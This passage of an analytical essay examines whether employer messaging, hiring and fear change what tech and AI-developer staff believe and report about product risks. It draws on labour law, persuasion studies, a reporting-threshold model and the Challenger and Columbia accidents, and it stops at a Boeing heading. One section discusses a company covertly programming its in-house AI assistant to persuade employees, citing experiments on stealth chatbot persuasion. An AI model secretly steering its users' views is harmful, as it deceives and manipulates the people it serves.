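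Nobody ruled on that argument, because Google settled with six engineers in March 2022 on terms that remain secret. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that none of the four dismissed engineers got their job back and that the documents would stay private. Spiers called the result about as much of a victory as the labour board could deliver, but said she had spent two years on the case because she wanted her job back.

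### What American law allows

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not threaten, punish or spy on them for doing so. The law clearly covers a walkout over harassment, pay and arbitration.

Employers may also argue against unions. Since 1947 the act has protected an employer's "views, argument, or opinion" unless they contain a threat of reprisal or force or a promise of benefit. A manager may therefore say that a union would slow down decisions, but not that the company will cancel a team's project if its members join one. The law restricts coercion much more strictly than deception. Since 1982 the labour board has generally refused to overturn union elections just because one side's campaign claims were false. Trying to convince staff that "unions suck" was therefore lawful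 in itself.

For decades companies could also require employees to attend meetings about the company's views on unions, under threat of discipline or dismissal. On 13 November 2024 the labour board ruled this illegal in a case about Amazon's meetings at its Staten Island warehouse, overturning a 1948 precedent, according to the NLRB's *Board Rules Captive-Audience Meetings Unlawful*. Voluntary meetings remained legal.

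The ban is fragile. Brill (2026), in *NLRB Won't Ax Captive Audience Ruling In Certification Row*, reported that two new Republican members of the board declined to overturn it in February 2026 in a case they considered unsuitable for doing so. In May a federal appeals panel doubted that Amazon had standing to challenge the ban, since the board had announced the rule without applying it to the company. The Senate has since confirmed a third Republican member, and the law firm Benesch interprets a filing by the board's general counsel as effectively urging the board to restore the old rule. However, the enlarged majority's first reversal concerned employees who lose their tempers during protests, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*.

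The federal ban does not cover an all-hands meeting about a military contract. A California law would have gone further by protecting employees who skipped meetings about their employer's political or religious opinions. In October 2026 a federal appeals court kept the law blocked, reasoning that it restricted speech based on content. *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law* (Bruenig, 2026) explains that one business group could sue because its members held all-hands meetings on political matters.

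### Protests about a product

Employees have much weaker protection when they object to what a company makes or whom it sells to. Sharon Block, a labour law expert at Harvard, told CNN that protected action needs an "immediate nexus" to working conditions, and that workers can find it hard to tell which actions qualify.

In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the labour board read the act's protection narrowly. Nursing home employees had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The board held that the act did not protect the call because they were worried about the residents, not their own working conditions. Engineers who warn that an AI model could hurt its users are in a similar position.

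Google made a broader version of this argument at the engineers' trial in August 2021. Its lawyer, Al Latham, said that even if the company had fired them for protesting about its customers, which it denied, the dismissals would have been legal. He knew of no case in eight decades in which the board had recognized workers' right to protest about their employer's choice of customers, Bloomberg reported. Tracy Clark, representing the board's general counsel, replied that Google's promise to be ethical was a key reason the engineers had taken their jobs, and that they also wanted a safe environment for their colleagues and the communities affected by the Trump administration's border policies.

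Clark's argument has some force at a company that recruited with the motto "Don't be evil". Its weakness is that nearly any business decision could become a working condition if the company had once advertised its values. The board's prosecutors dismissed three of the engineers' claims under President Trump and revived them under President Biden, but the settlement left the question open.

Suppose that engineers at an AI developer write three petitions about the same rushed model launch. The law protects the first, a complaint about 80-hour weeks. It probably also protects the second, a complaint that managers punish people who report faults, because this concerns the engineers' treatment at work. The third, a warning that the model could help a stranger make a weapon, is the most important for public safety but the least likely to be protected, so a lawyer might advise the engineers to write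 about their hours instead.

The act also excludes supervisors, which probably rules out many of the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Pichai. It usually doesn't protect an engineer who complains alone without trying to involve colleagues. Whistleblower statutes may cover some of these people.

### Google's dismissals in 2024

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Members of No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign that grew out of a 2021 anonymous letter by workers at both companies, argue that weak oversight makes violent uses likely. Google has said that the contract serves ordinary government ministries and is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work.

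On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in total by the campaign's count.

Google said protesters had physically impeded colleagues, and that it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was personally involved in disruption inside its buildings. The campaign said Google had also fired bystanders and was retaliating against critics of the contract. Dismissed workers took their case to the labour board. Even a protest about working conditions can lose legal protection if employees occupy the premises, so Google had a stronger case against people who sat in Kurian's office than against anyone who only stood nearby.

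Chris Rackow, Google's head of global security, told the rest of the staff in a memo that the protesters had taken over office space and made colleagues feel threatened. He wrote that anyone who believed Google would overlook such conduct should "think again". Pichai then praised the company's culture of open discussion in a post, but said that Google was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

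Rackow warned staff about conduct they could easily recognise and avoid. Pichai's wording was broader, because whether an issue is disruptive depends partly on how management and colleagues react to it. An employee who wanted to ask about Nimbus at the next all-hands meeting could not tell from the post whether the question was still acceptable.

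## Whether employer messages change what employees believe

Suppose Google's staff asked fewer questions about Project Nimbus after the dismissals of April 2024. Management might have persuaded doubters that the contract was acceptable. Or the doubters might have kept their opinion but stopped voicing it, or left and been replaced by people with no objection. An executive at an all-hands meeting could not tell which had happened from the drop in questions alone.

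### Persuasion, concealment and turnover

Turnover alone can look like persuasion. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, 400 doubt that a product is safe. Over two years, 200 of the doubters resign, and the company replaces them with 150 believers and 50 doubters. The share of doubters falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind. If management compared anonymous surveys from the start and end of that period, it would probably credit its town halls for the drop.

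To tell the explanations apart, a company would have to follow the same employees over time, compare their signed and anonymous answers, and record the views of people who join or leave.

| What happened | Signed answers | Anonymous answers from people who stayed | Leavers compared with newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs changed | More favourable | More favourable | Similar views |
| People hid their beliefs | More favourable | Unchanged | Similar views |
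| Doubters left and believers joined | More favourable overall | Unchanged | Leavers more doubtful |

All three can happen at once, and events can change opinions too. Staff may feel reassured because a product ran for a year without an accident, whatever executives told them. To measure the effect of a message, the company would therefore need a comparison group, such as offices that hear it a month after the rest.

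Employees may answer too cautiously even in an anonymous survey if they don't trust the anonymity. One remedy is to pay them for accurate forecasts, for example of how many serious faults customers will report next quarter. An engineer who expects ten but writes two to please management would then earn less.

### Political messages from employers

Some American employers tell their staff which candidates or policies to support. In April 2015, the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez surveyed a nationally representative sample of workers about this. He wrote in The American Prospect that 13% had heard from their employer about specific issues or candidates, and another 11% had heard only about registering and voting. About 7% of all workers, or 28% of those contacted, described messages that made them uncomfortable or contained economic threats. Most of those contacted did not feel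 intimidated, according to *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*, his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network.

Some workers thought their employers' messages had influenced them. According to IBEW Local 3, a union branch that reported on Hertel-Fernandez's research, 15% said they had become more likely to vote for their employer's favoured candidate. This is presumably 15% of the workers who had received messages, because only 13% of all workers had employers who raised issues or candidates at all. Hertel-Fernandez warned that such self-reports were not "definitive evidence of a causal effect". Workers who already liked the candidate might credit the company's messages, and others might not want to admit that their boss had swayed them.

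Workers may also change their votes without changing their beliefs. In *Office Politics*, Hertel-Fernandez proposed that workers respond more to a manager's political requests when they have less bargaining power. Consistent with this, lower-income workers were substantially more likely to report fear of coercion or actual retaliation, according to his book on the subject. A good argument should convince workers about equally whether or not they can easily find another job, so if responses depend on bargaining power, many of them are probably compliance. Engineers had weaker job prospects in 2026 than in 2018, so the smaller protests over military AI do not show that Google's arguments had become more convincing.

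### Campaigns before union elections

Employers' campaigns against unions provide much more data because each one ends in a vote. For *No Holds Barred* (2009), Bronfenbrenner drew a random sample of 1,004 American union elections held between 1999 and 2003, each with at least 50 eligible voters. The lead union organisers answered detailed questions about 562 of them. Employers campaigned against the union in 96% of these elections and held compulsory meetings in 89%, with an average of about ten meetings.

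Unions won 48% of the elections in which the employer campaigned and 72% of those in which it did not, though the second figure is based on only about 22 elections. Bronfenbrenner also counted the tactics each employer used, including letters, meetings, threats and dismissals.

| Employer's campaign | Share of elections | Union win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No tactics | 6% | 72% |
| 1 to 4 tactics | 10% | 65% |
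| 5 to 9 tactics | 30% | 40% |
| 10 or more tactics | 54% | 45% |

Unions did slightly better against the most aggressive employer campaigns than against moderate ones. Bronfenbrenner thinks this is probably because employers can often defeat a union with milder methods and use the harshest ones only where they think the union has a good chance of winning.

This kind of selection can hide a campaign's effect or even reverse it. Suppose one employer expects 65% of its staff to vote for a union, campaigns hard and cuts the vote to 55%. Another expects 45%, posts a few letters and cuts it to 42%. Comparing only the results would suggest that hard campaigning raises support for unions by 13 points, when the first employer's campaign lowered it by 10. Comparing technology companies raises the same problem. Google held its town halls on AI ethics because thousands of employees objected to Maven,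 so a simple comparison with a company that had no such dispute would make the town halls look useless.

The votes are also poor evidence about beliefs. Employers threatened to close the workplace in 57% of the elections and dismissed union activists in 34%. A worker who votes no after such a threat may still think the union's complaints are justified. Bronfenbrenner would have preferred to ask workers how the campaign had affected their vote, but thought that fear would distort their answers and that university ethics boards would probably refuse permission. She relied instead on organisers, who have an interest in blaming employers for defeats, although she reports that labour board decisions and campaign documents repeatedly confirmed their accounts.

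### Coming to believe one's own argument

Companies often ask employees to defend company decisions to other people. Managers defend a contract to their teams, and Facebook gave staff a chatbot, Liam Bot, whose answers they could repeat to relatives. Arguing for the company may change the employee's beliefs more than the listener's.

Competitive debating offers an unusually clean test of self-persuasion because organisers assign each team a side at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. The debaters learned the topic and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and answered a survey just before speaking. One motion was that the house regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents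 in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. If true, this would help one side's case.

Before preparing, debaters on the two sides held the same factual beliefs on average. Afterwards, they rated facts that helped their own side as more likely to be true, leaving a gap of 7.2 percentage points between the two sides, or 0.26 standard deviations. They also became more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, with a gap of 5.9 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. Each figure is the distance between two opposed groups, so a typical debater moved only about half as far from neutral.

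The debaters had reason to answer honestly, because accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 did not significantly reduce either gap. Listening to the other side's arguments for an hour also made little difference. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, and the gap in confidence widened to about 8. This is discouraging for companies that hope debate between supporters and critics will correct the bias of people who have already taken a side.

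The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in laboratory studies. Before the debate, the side debaters had been assigned made almost no difference to how they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. They seem to have changed their view of the facts more than their willingness to support a cause. If employees react in the same way, a manager who defends a product for a living might keep the same moral views about harm but lower their estimate of how likely it is, which is the estimate a safety report depends on.

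These results may not carry over to a company. The debaters argued about balanced topics on which many had no strong opinion, whereas an engineer who has seen a model fail has evidence that a few talking points may not outweigh. Employees can also refuse the task or perform it without conviction. The researchers surveyed debaters within about an hour, so the results do not show whether the new beliefs lasted a week. The effect could also be stronger at a company, because a product manager may defend the same product for years, while the debaters had only 15 minutes to convince themselves. The debaters' beliefs shifted partly because they put more effort into finding arguments for their own side, which a public relations job also requires. More experienced debaters showed less bias about facts but not about the strength of their case, so practice gives only partial protection.

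### Why denial can spread among colleagues

Employees can also talk themselves into optimism without any message from management. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, built an economic model of how this happens. Each member of a group decides whether to work on a joint project (e = 1) or stop (e = 0), and working costs some effort. Each person eventually receives

U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

Here θ is the value of the project, ē is the average effort of everyone else, and α is the weight of the person's own work in their result. Everyone receives the same good or bad news about θ. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread in proportion to what they expect. They can therefore accept bad news and act on it, or feel better by ignoring it or explaining it away.

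Suppose α is 0.2 and the bad news means θ is −5, so the project does harm. An engineer who accepts the news stops working. If all the engineer's colleagues stop too, the result is zero and there is nothing to dread. If they all carry on, the engineer expects a result of −5 × 0.8 = −4 and cannot prevent it.

An engineer in denial keeps working, which takes effort and makes their own result worse by another 5 × 0.2 = 1. These drawbacks are the same whatever colleagues do. But the dread that denial relieves grows from 0 to 4 when colleagues keep working too, so each person who ignores the warning makes it more tempting for the next one to ignore it.

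The opposite happens if the bad news is only that the project will disappoint. With θ at 1, colleagues who carry on give the engineer a benefit of 0.8, which makes the truth easier to accept. So denial spreads when other people's work makes a bad outcome worse, and limits itself when their work still helps.

Bénabou found that two groups with the same information can settle into opposite views, one realistic and the other in denial. He also found that beliefs tend to pass down a hierarchy, because a leader's decisions affect subordinates more than theirs affect the leader. An executive who ignores a warning and continues the project makes it harder emotionally for everyone below to accept the warning, even without making a speech.

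The mechanism may be stronger at an AI developer than at most companies. An engineer who thinks a trading system will bankrupt the firm can escape most of the loss by resigning, but one who thinks a model could cause a catastrophe for everyone would still be exposed if colleagues finished the work. This is an application of Bénabou's theory, though, and he noted that nobody had yet formally studied such motivated beliefs at the level of a firm or market. He relied on individual experiments and on investigations of disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. His mechanism also requires people to have some control over which evidence they remember or take seriously, and a fault that appears on a dashboard every morning is harder to forget than a warning in last year's report.

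### Money and hiring

Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares, which gives them a reason to hope the product succeeds. Hope can distort forecasts even when people are paid to be accurate. Bénabou cites an experiment by Guy Mayraz in which people assigned to be buyers or sellers predicted a future price, and their predictions depended on whether they would gain from a high or low price. Schwardmann and colleagues review a financial advice experiment with only 99 participants, in which advisers who earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it themselves.

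Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. Bénabou describes research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who worked in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into investments, before the 2008 financial crisis. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell. Because they were risking their own money, they probably believed the industry's optimism rather than just repeating it at work.

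These studies do not measure the effect of giving employees shares. The securitisation managers may have chosen their jobs because they were already optimistic about housing, and an engineer may accept shares in an AI developer for a similar reason. Shares also give employees a motive to prevent any disaster that would destroy the company's value. An employee who owns shares might worry more about a fault that could lead to a ruinous lawsuit than about harm mainly to outsiders.

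Hiring can produce agreement without changing anybody's mind. The economist Eric Van den Steen explained how in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010). When people's results depend on one another's decisions, they prefer colleagues who share their view of the right course of action, because they expect those colleagues to decide correctly. Managers therefore hire people who agree with them, and applicants look for like-minded employers, so staff end up agreeing with one another more than the general population does. In Van den Steen's model, colleagues also come to agree by learning from the same experiences.

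In most jobs, people do not seem to sort themselves by politics. The Economic Policy Institute's *Power and politics in the U.S. workplace* reports that most of the more than 1,200 American workers surveyed had not chosen their workplace for the political views of its managers or staff, and that over 60% worked with people of different political affiliations. But party politics has little to do with how most companies make their products, whereas opinions about the dangers of AI affect daily decisions at an AI developer, so Van den Steen's reasoning predicts much stronger sorting there. Companies can also sort people internally. Microsoft's offer to move employees who objected to military work was considerate, but any team they left would have had fewer doubters.

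### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

A company could try to influence its staff by programming the AI assistant they use every day to favour its position. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a similar method on political opinions. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

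Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers concluded that experiments with open persuasion probably exaggerate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users to have such a conversation.

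An employer can require staff to complete a training session with a chatbot, so the open conversation is a better guide to what a determined company might do than to ordinary political life. The covert result may also understate the risk at work, because the chatbot could argue only when an economic policy came up, whereas people who build a product mention it constantly.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared open persuasion by AI with persuasion by skilled people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters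 did. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, AI raised more than three times as much money as professional fundraisers, so its influence extended beyond survey answers.

The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to writing at human length and speed, the models made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. An engineer who knows the product could catch more of the errors, but probably not in a subject outside their speciality, such as military procurement law.

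Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A company that wanted lasting agreement would have to keep repeating its message, but a change of opinion that lasts a month is enough if the company only needs agreement for a launch next week.

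### Why an employer's own tool could differ

Participants in both experiments were not discussing their own employer's product, and the chatbot had no influence over their pay or promotion. An in-house assistant could be less persuasive because staff know whose interests it serves. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Those who first read that the model was biased against their party changed their minds 28% less than the others and argued back more. Employees might be similarly suspicious of a tool written by their company's public relations department. But 72% of the effect remained, and staff may trust an assistant that has helped them with their code all year.

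Fear could also make an employer's chatbot look more persuasive than it is. Employees who suspect that managers can read the conversation may agree with the chatbot just to end the conversation, and a company that measured success from the transcripts would count them as persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or to AI, and no participant's job depended on their answers.

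A company might influence its staff without intending to. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes Yale research showing that chatbots asked for historical facts can modestly shift people's opinions, even when the facts are accurate and nobody has instructed the chatbot to persuade. The researchers suggested that frequent use could increase the effect. However, the small effect after eight weeks of deliberate covert argument is evidence against a large build-up, at least on one political issue.

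Experiments may also be a poor guide to everyday use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world, even though every political campaign can now use AI persuasion. Outsiders would have little chance of noticing such effects inside a company.

### What a direct test would need

None of these researchers surveyed a technology company's staff before and after a campaign about one of its products. The closest evidence comes from people who were voting on a union, debating for a prize or chatting with a stranger. Each group had different reasons to change their minds or to pretend they had.

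Companies are well placed to gather the missing evidence on whether their messages change beliefs, since they can survey the same employees repeatedly and choose who hears a message first. Employees would have to trust that managers could not see individual answers, so an outside body would probably need to hold the data. Managers would also have to accept the results even if they showed that town halls had frightened employees rather than convinced them.

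A company may also have too few employees to detect a small effect. With two equal groups and a single survey, a study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is about the gap between opposing debaters. It would need more than 13,000 in each to detect an effect as small as the covert chatbot's. Surveying everyone beforehand as well would reduce those numbers, but an AI developer with a few thousand employees could still run a weak covert campaign for months without being able to tell whether it had worked.

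## How changed beliefs and fear reduce risk reports

A small change in belief can greatly affect safety, because people who notice a possible fault are often unsure whether to report it. Suppose several engineers at an AI developer see a strange test result a week before a launch. Each must weigh the good a report might do against the trouble it might bring. A simple model of that choice shows how either reassurance or fear could prevent most reports, and why managers would struggle to tell which was the cause. The model's numbers are invented, but investigations into two space shuttle accidents and Boeing's safety culture give some idea of how well its reasoning fits real organisations.

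### One employee's decision

In the model, an employee reports a possible fault when

p q B > r L

Here p is the employee's estimate of the chance that the fault will cause harm, q is the chance that a report would help to prevent it, and B is the value the employee places on averting it. On the other side, r is the chance of retaliation and L is what retaliation would cost the employee. The employee speaks up when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost. Dividing both sides by qB gives the reporting threshold:

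p* = rL / (qB)

Suppose B is 100 units and L is 20, so the employee minds the harm five times as much as the retaliation. If q is 0.2 and r is 0.1, the threshold is (0.1 × 20) / (0.2 × 100), or 10%. An engineer who puts the chance of harm at 12% reports it, but one who puts it at 8% does not, even though an 8% chance of serious harm is still worrying.

Witnesses to the same fault will form different estimates. Suppose these follow a normal distribution with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The threshold is then one standard deviation above the mean, so about 16% of witnesses report. If ten witnesses decide independently, there is an 82% chance that at least one reports. Management will probably hear about the fault even though most witnesses say nothing.

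Now suppose executives tell everyone that the product is safe, and each witness's estimate falls by two percentage points. Only about 2% of witnesses are still above the threshold, and the chance of at least one report drops to 21%. A shift of this size is plausible, since the debaters in the study by Schwardmann and colleagues moved their estimates by about 3.6 points. However, going from 8% to 6% means lowering the estimate by a quarter, which may take more persuasion.

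The fall is so steep partly because these witnesses nearly agree. With a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 2, the same campaign would cut the chance of a report only from about 97% to 82%. Differences of opinion therefore protect an organisation, and a company that hires like-minded people loses some of that protection. Real employees also don't multiply probabilities. Some will report a danger whatever the consequences for them, and one such person among the ten witnesses would be enough to ensure a report.

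### Three causes of the same silence

Staff can stop reporting risks without changing their minds about the product. If they see a colleague punished and raise their estimate of r from 10% to 12%, the threshold rises to 12%. If they see that earlier reports changed nothing and lower their estimate of q from 20% to about 17%, the threshold rises by the same amount.

| Situation | Average estimate of harm | Reporting threshold | Each witness reports | At least one of ten reports |
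|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 8% | 10% | 16% | 82% |
| Reassurance lowers p | 6% | 10% | 2% | 21% |
| Fear raises r to 12% | 8% | 12% | 2% | 21% |
| Futility lowers q to about 17% | 8% | 12% | 2% | 21% |

A manager who counts reports would see the same fall whether witnesses had been reassured, were afraid, or had given up, or engineers had fixed the faults. To tell reassurance from the other causes, the company would have to ask witnesses to estimate the harm in a survey they trusted. The average estimate would be 6% if reassurance had worked and 8% if witnesses were afraid or had given up.

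One message can also both change beliefs and increase fear. An executive might say, in a tone that makes doubters sound disloyal, that the product is safe. If that lowers the average estimate of the risk to 6% and raises the threshold for reporting to 12%, the chance that any of ten witnesses will report is about 1%.

Better protection from retaliation can offset some of the effect of persuasion. If the average estimate has fallen to 6%, cutting the chance of retaliation from 10% to 8% lowers the threshold to 8% and restores the original 82%. This works only while people still have some doubt.

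### When witnesses are not independent

The 82% and 21% figures assume that ten witnesses judge a fault independently. A message that reaches all of them makes their judgments less independent, because it can lead them to dismiss the same evidence for the same reason. In the extreme case, they all adopt one respected expert's estimate. If that estimate comes from the original distribution, either everyone reports or nobody does, and the chance of a report is 16% instead of 82%.

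One witness's silence can also lead others to stay silent. An engineer who hears no objections may conclude that colleagues have checked the result and found it harmless, which lowers p. The engineer may also assume that someone else has already reported it and that another report would add little, which lowers q. Counting the people who could have seen a fault therefore overstates how well an organisation can detect it.

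### Whether the lost reports are false alarms

Management can reasonably argue that if the product is safer than staff believe, the campaign corrected a mistake, and the missing reports would have been false alarms that wasted time. Executives sometimes have better information than worried engineers.

One way to test this reply is to compare the reports that a campaign prevents when a hazard is real with those it prevents when there is none. Suppose that real hazards produce the estimates in the worked example, which average 8%, and that harmless oddities look slightly less alarming and produce estimates that average 6%. The campaign lowers both sets of estimates by two percentage points.

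| Chance that at least one of ten witnesses reports | Hazard is real | No hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 82% | 21% |
| After the campaign | 21% | 1% |

Suppose also that only 6 in every 100 strange results point to a real hazard, so management is right that most worries are unfounded. Before the campaign, staff report about five of the six hazards and raise 19 false alarms. Afterwards, they report about one hazard and raise one false alarm. The company avoids 18 pointless investigations but misses nearly four more hazards.

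Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the harm is worth 100 units and the company values it as its employees do. Only one report in five helps, so the lost reports would have averted about 3.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 74 units of harm, or about 4 units for each of the 18 false alarms avoided. The campaign is therefore worthwhile only if investigating a false alarm costs more than about 4% of the harm at stake. That may be true for a fault that annoys customers, but it is unlikely for one that could kill people.

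A true message does not have to hide real hazards. If engineers trace a strange result to a broken sensor and show their colleagues the data, they lower estimates of harm only where there is no hazard. A general assurance that the product is safe also lowers estimates where the hazard is real. This is most dangerous when the warning signs are faint or few people can see them. If strong signs of a real hazard led witnesses to an average estimate of 12%, the campaign would reduce it to 10%. With ten witnesses, at least one would still almost certainly report, but with only one, the chance of a report would fall from 84% to 50%.

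### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket joint, letting hot gas escape. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. In the model, a manager with the lower estimate would have to consider the harm 1,000 times as bad as an engineer with the higher estimate does before finding the risk worth reporting.

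Engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure for the main engines alone at 1 in 300, while the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman wrote that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "for internal or external consumption". He did not say whether it was trying to convince its own staff.

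Other evidence on that point is mixed. From 1982, NASA described the shuttle as "operational", although it was still experimental. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes a senior NASA official, Richard Truly, who did not think the label had "fooled anybody within the program". But the presidential commission on the Challenger accident thought managers might have forgotten that the shuttle was experimental, partly because of "their own well-nurtured image of the program". If so, managers had come to believe their own publicity, much as debaters come to believe the side they argue.

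The sociologist Diane Vaughan thought habit was more important. She began her research expecting to find misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. In the archives she found people who had consistently followed NASA's procedures. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers studied the damage, tried a repair and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. The shuttle kept coming back, so they accepted slightly worse damage the next time.

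Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Behaviour that outsiders would see as deviant can become "normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation", as she put it in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. The process lowers p without a campaign, because staff persuade one another through a series of reasonable-looking technical decisions. NASA closed the joint problem in its reporting system the month before the accident.

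The successful flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th launch. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79%, so the record barely helped show whether the engineers' estimate or the managers' was right. Feynman also objected to how officials interpreted O-ring damage. Gas had eroded one ring by a third of its radius, and they called this a safety factor of three, although the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all.

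On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and the forecast was much colder. NASA managers challenged them in a conference call among 34 people at three sites. Engineers usually had to show that a flight was safe, but this time managers expected them to prove that it was unsafe, and the engineers had too little data on cold O-rings to do so.

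Thiokol's managers then met privately, and a senior vice-president told colleagues to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Only the managers voted, and the company withdrew its objection. When a NASA official asked if anyone had anything to add, nobody answered. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the engineers who still disagreed later testified that management's authority intimidated them, that they were used to leaving decisions to managers, and that they lacked the figures to object further.

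The engineers had crossed their reporting threshold, so the model explains their later silence better than their initial objection. Managers also have a threshold for acting on a report. NASA's managers asked for proof of danger, which set that threshold close to certainty and reduced q almost to zero for anyone with strong but incomplete evidence. Pressure from a customer and years of habit explain most of this, and neither was a planned effort to change what the engineers believed.

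### Columbia

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off *Columbia*'s fuel tank and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. The damaged shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth 16 days later, again killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers asked three times during the mission for military images of the wing, which NASA never obtained, and that NASA missed eight other opportunities to learn more.

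Managers had become used to foam coming off the tank. It had come off the same part on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and every damaged shuttle had landed safely. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, repeatedly described foam damage as a maintenance matter. A tile specialist encouraged this view, although he lacked the expertise to assess the panels on the wing's leading edge. His influence resembles the case in which everyone adopts one expert's estimate.

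Managers would ask for images only if engineers could show a "mandatory" need for them, but the engineers needed the images to show that the wing was in danger. They relied instead on a computer model of debris damage, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed to handle. They briefed the mission's engineering support staff for 40 minutes, but the management team heard a three-minute version that left out most of the uncertainty.

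Some engineers on the team that assessed the damage were also afraid. They told investigators they had expected peers and managers to single them out for ridicule if they pressed their concerns. Ridicule is a smaller loss than dismissal but much more likely. In the model, a 50% chance of a loss worth 4 units deters an employee as much as a 10% chance of a loss worth 20. A company's staff could therefore be fearful even if it has no record of punishing anyone for raising a concern.

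Many engineers also underestimated the danger, so fear is only part of the explanation. Several met on 27 January and all agreed that the foam had not endangered the flight, though they knew most of their colleagues still wanted images. Others stayed late to simulate a landing with two flat tyres, but did not consider that the shuttle might break up before it landed. Even after the accident, the head of the shuttle programme told journalists he doubted foam was the cause. He may have been defending himself, but his statement fits the board's view that managers sincerely believed foam was harmless.

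NASA's safety staff did not provide an independent check. They attended the relevant meetings but mostly listened and agreed. A safety contractor asked whether anyone from the safety side had been involved in the assessment, and learned that one engineer had taken part and accepted its conclusion. Because that engineer had taken part, their agreement was not an independent review.

Better reporting might have saved the crew, but this is far from certain. NASA later concluded that the shuttle *Atlantis* could have attempted a rescue if managers had understood the damage within the first week. The rescue would have required flawless preparation and exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. Even for a report that managers took seriously, q was therefore realistically well below 1.

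Ham's remarks in meetings may have changed some minds, but nothing in the board's account suggests that she or anyone else planned to change what staff believed. She was repeating a view that earlier flight reviews had approved. NASA's leaders did send a broader message in the 1990s with the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", while making deep cuts to safety staff. The board thought employees learned from these actions that efficiency mattered more than safety, whatever their leaders said. *Columbia* is therefore mainly a case of habit and pressure, with some persuasion by example.

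The similarity between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents gives some support to Vaughan's theory, but the *Columbia* investigation was not an independent test of it. The board cited her book throughout its comparison of the accidents, and Columbia Magazine reports that the board invited her to join. NASA made many changes after *Challenger*, including a new headquarters safety office, and created formal procedures for dissent after *Columbia*.

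### Boeing

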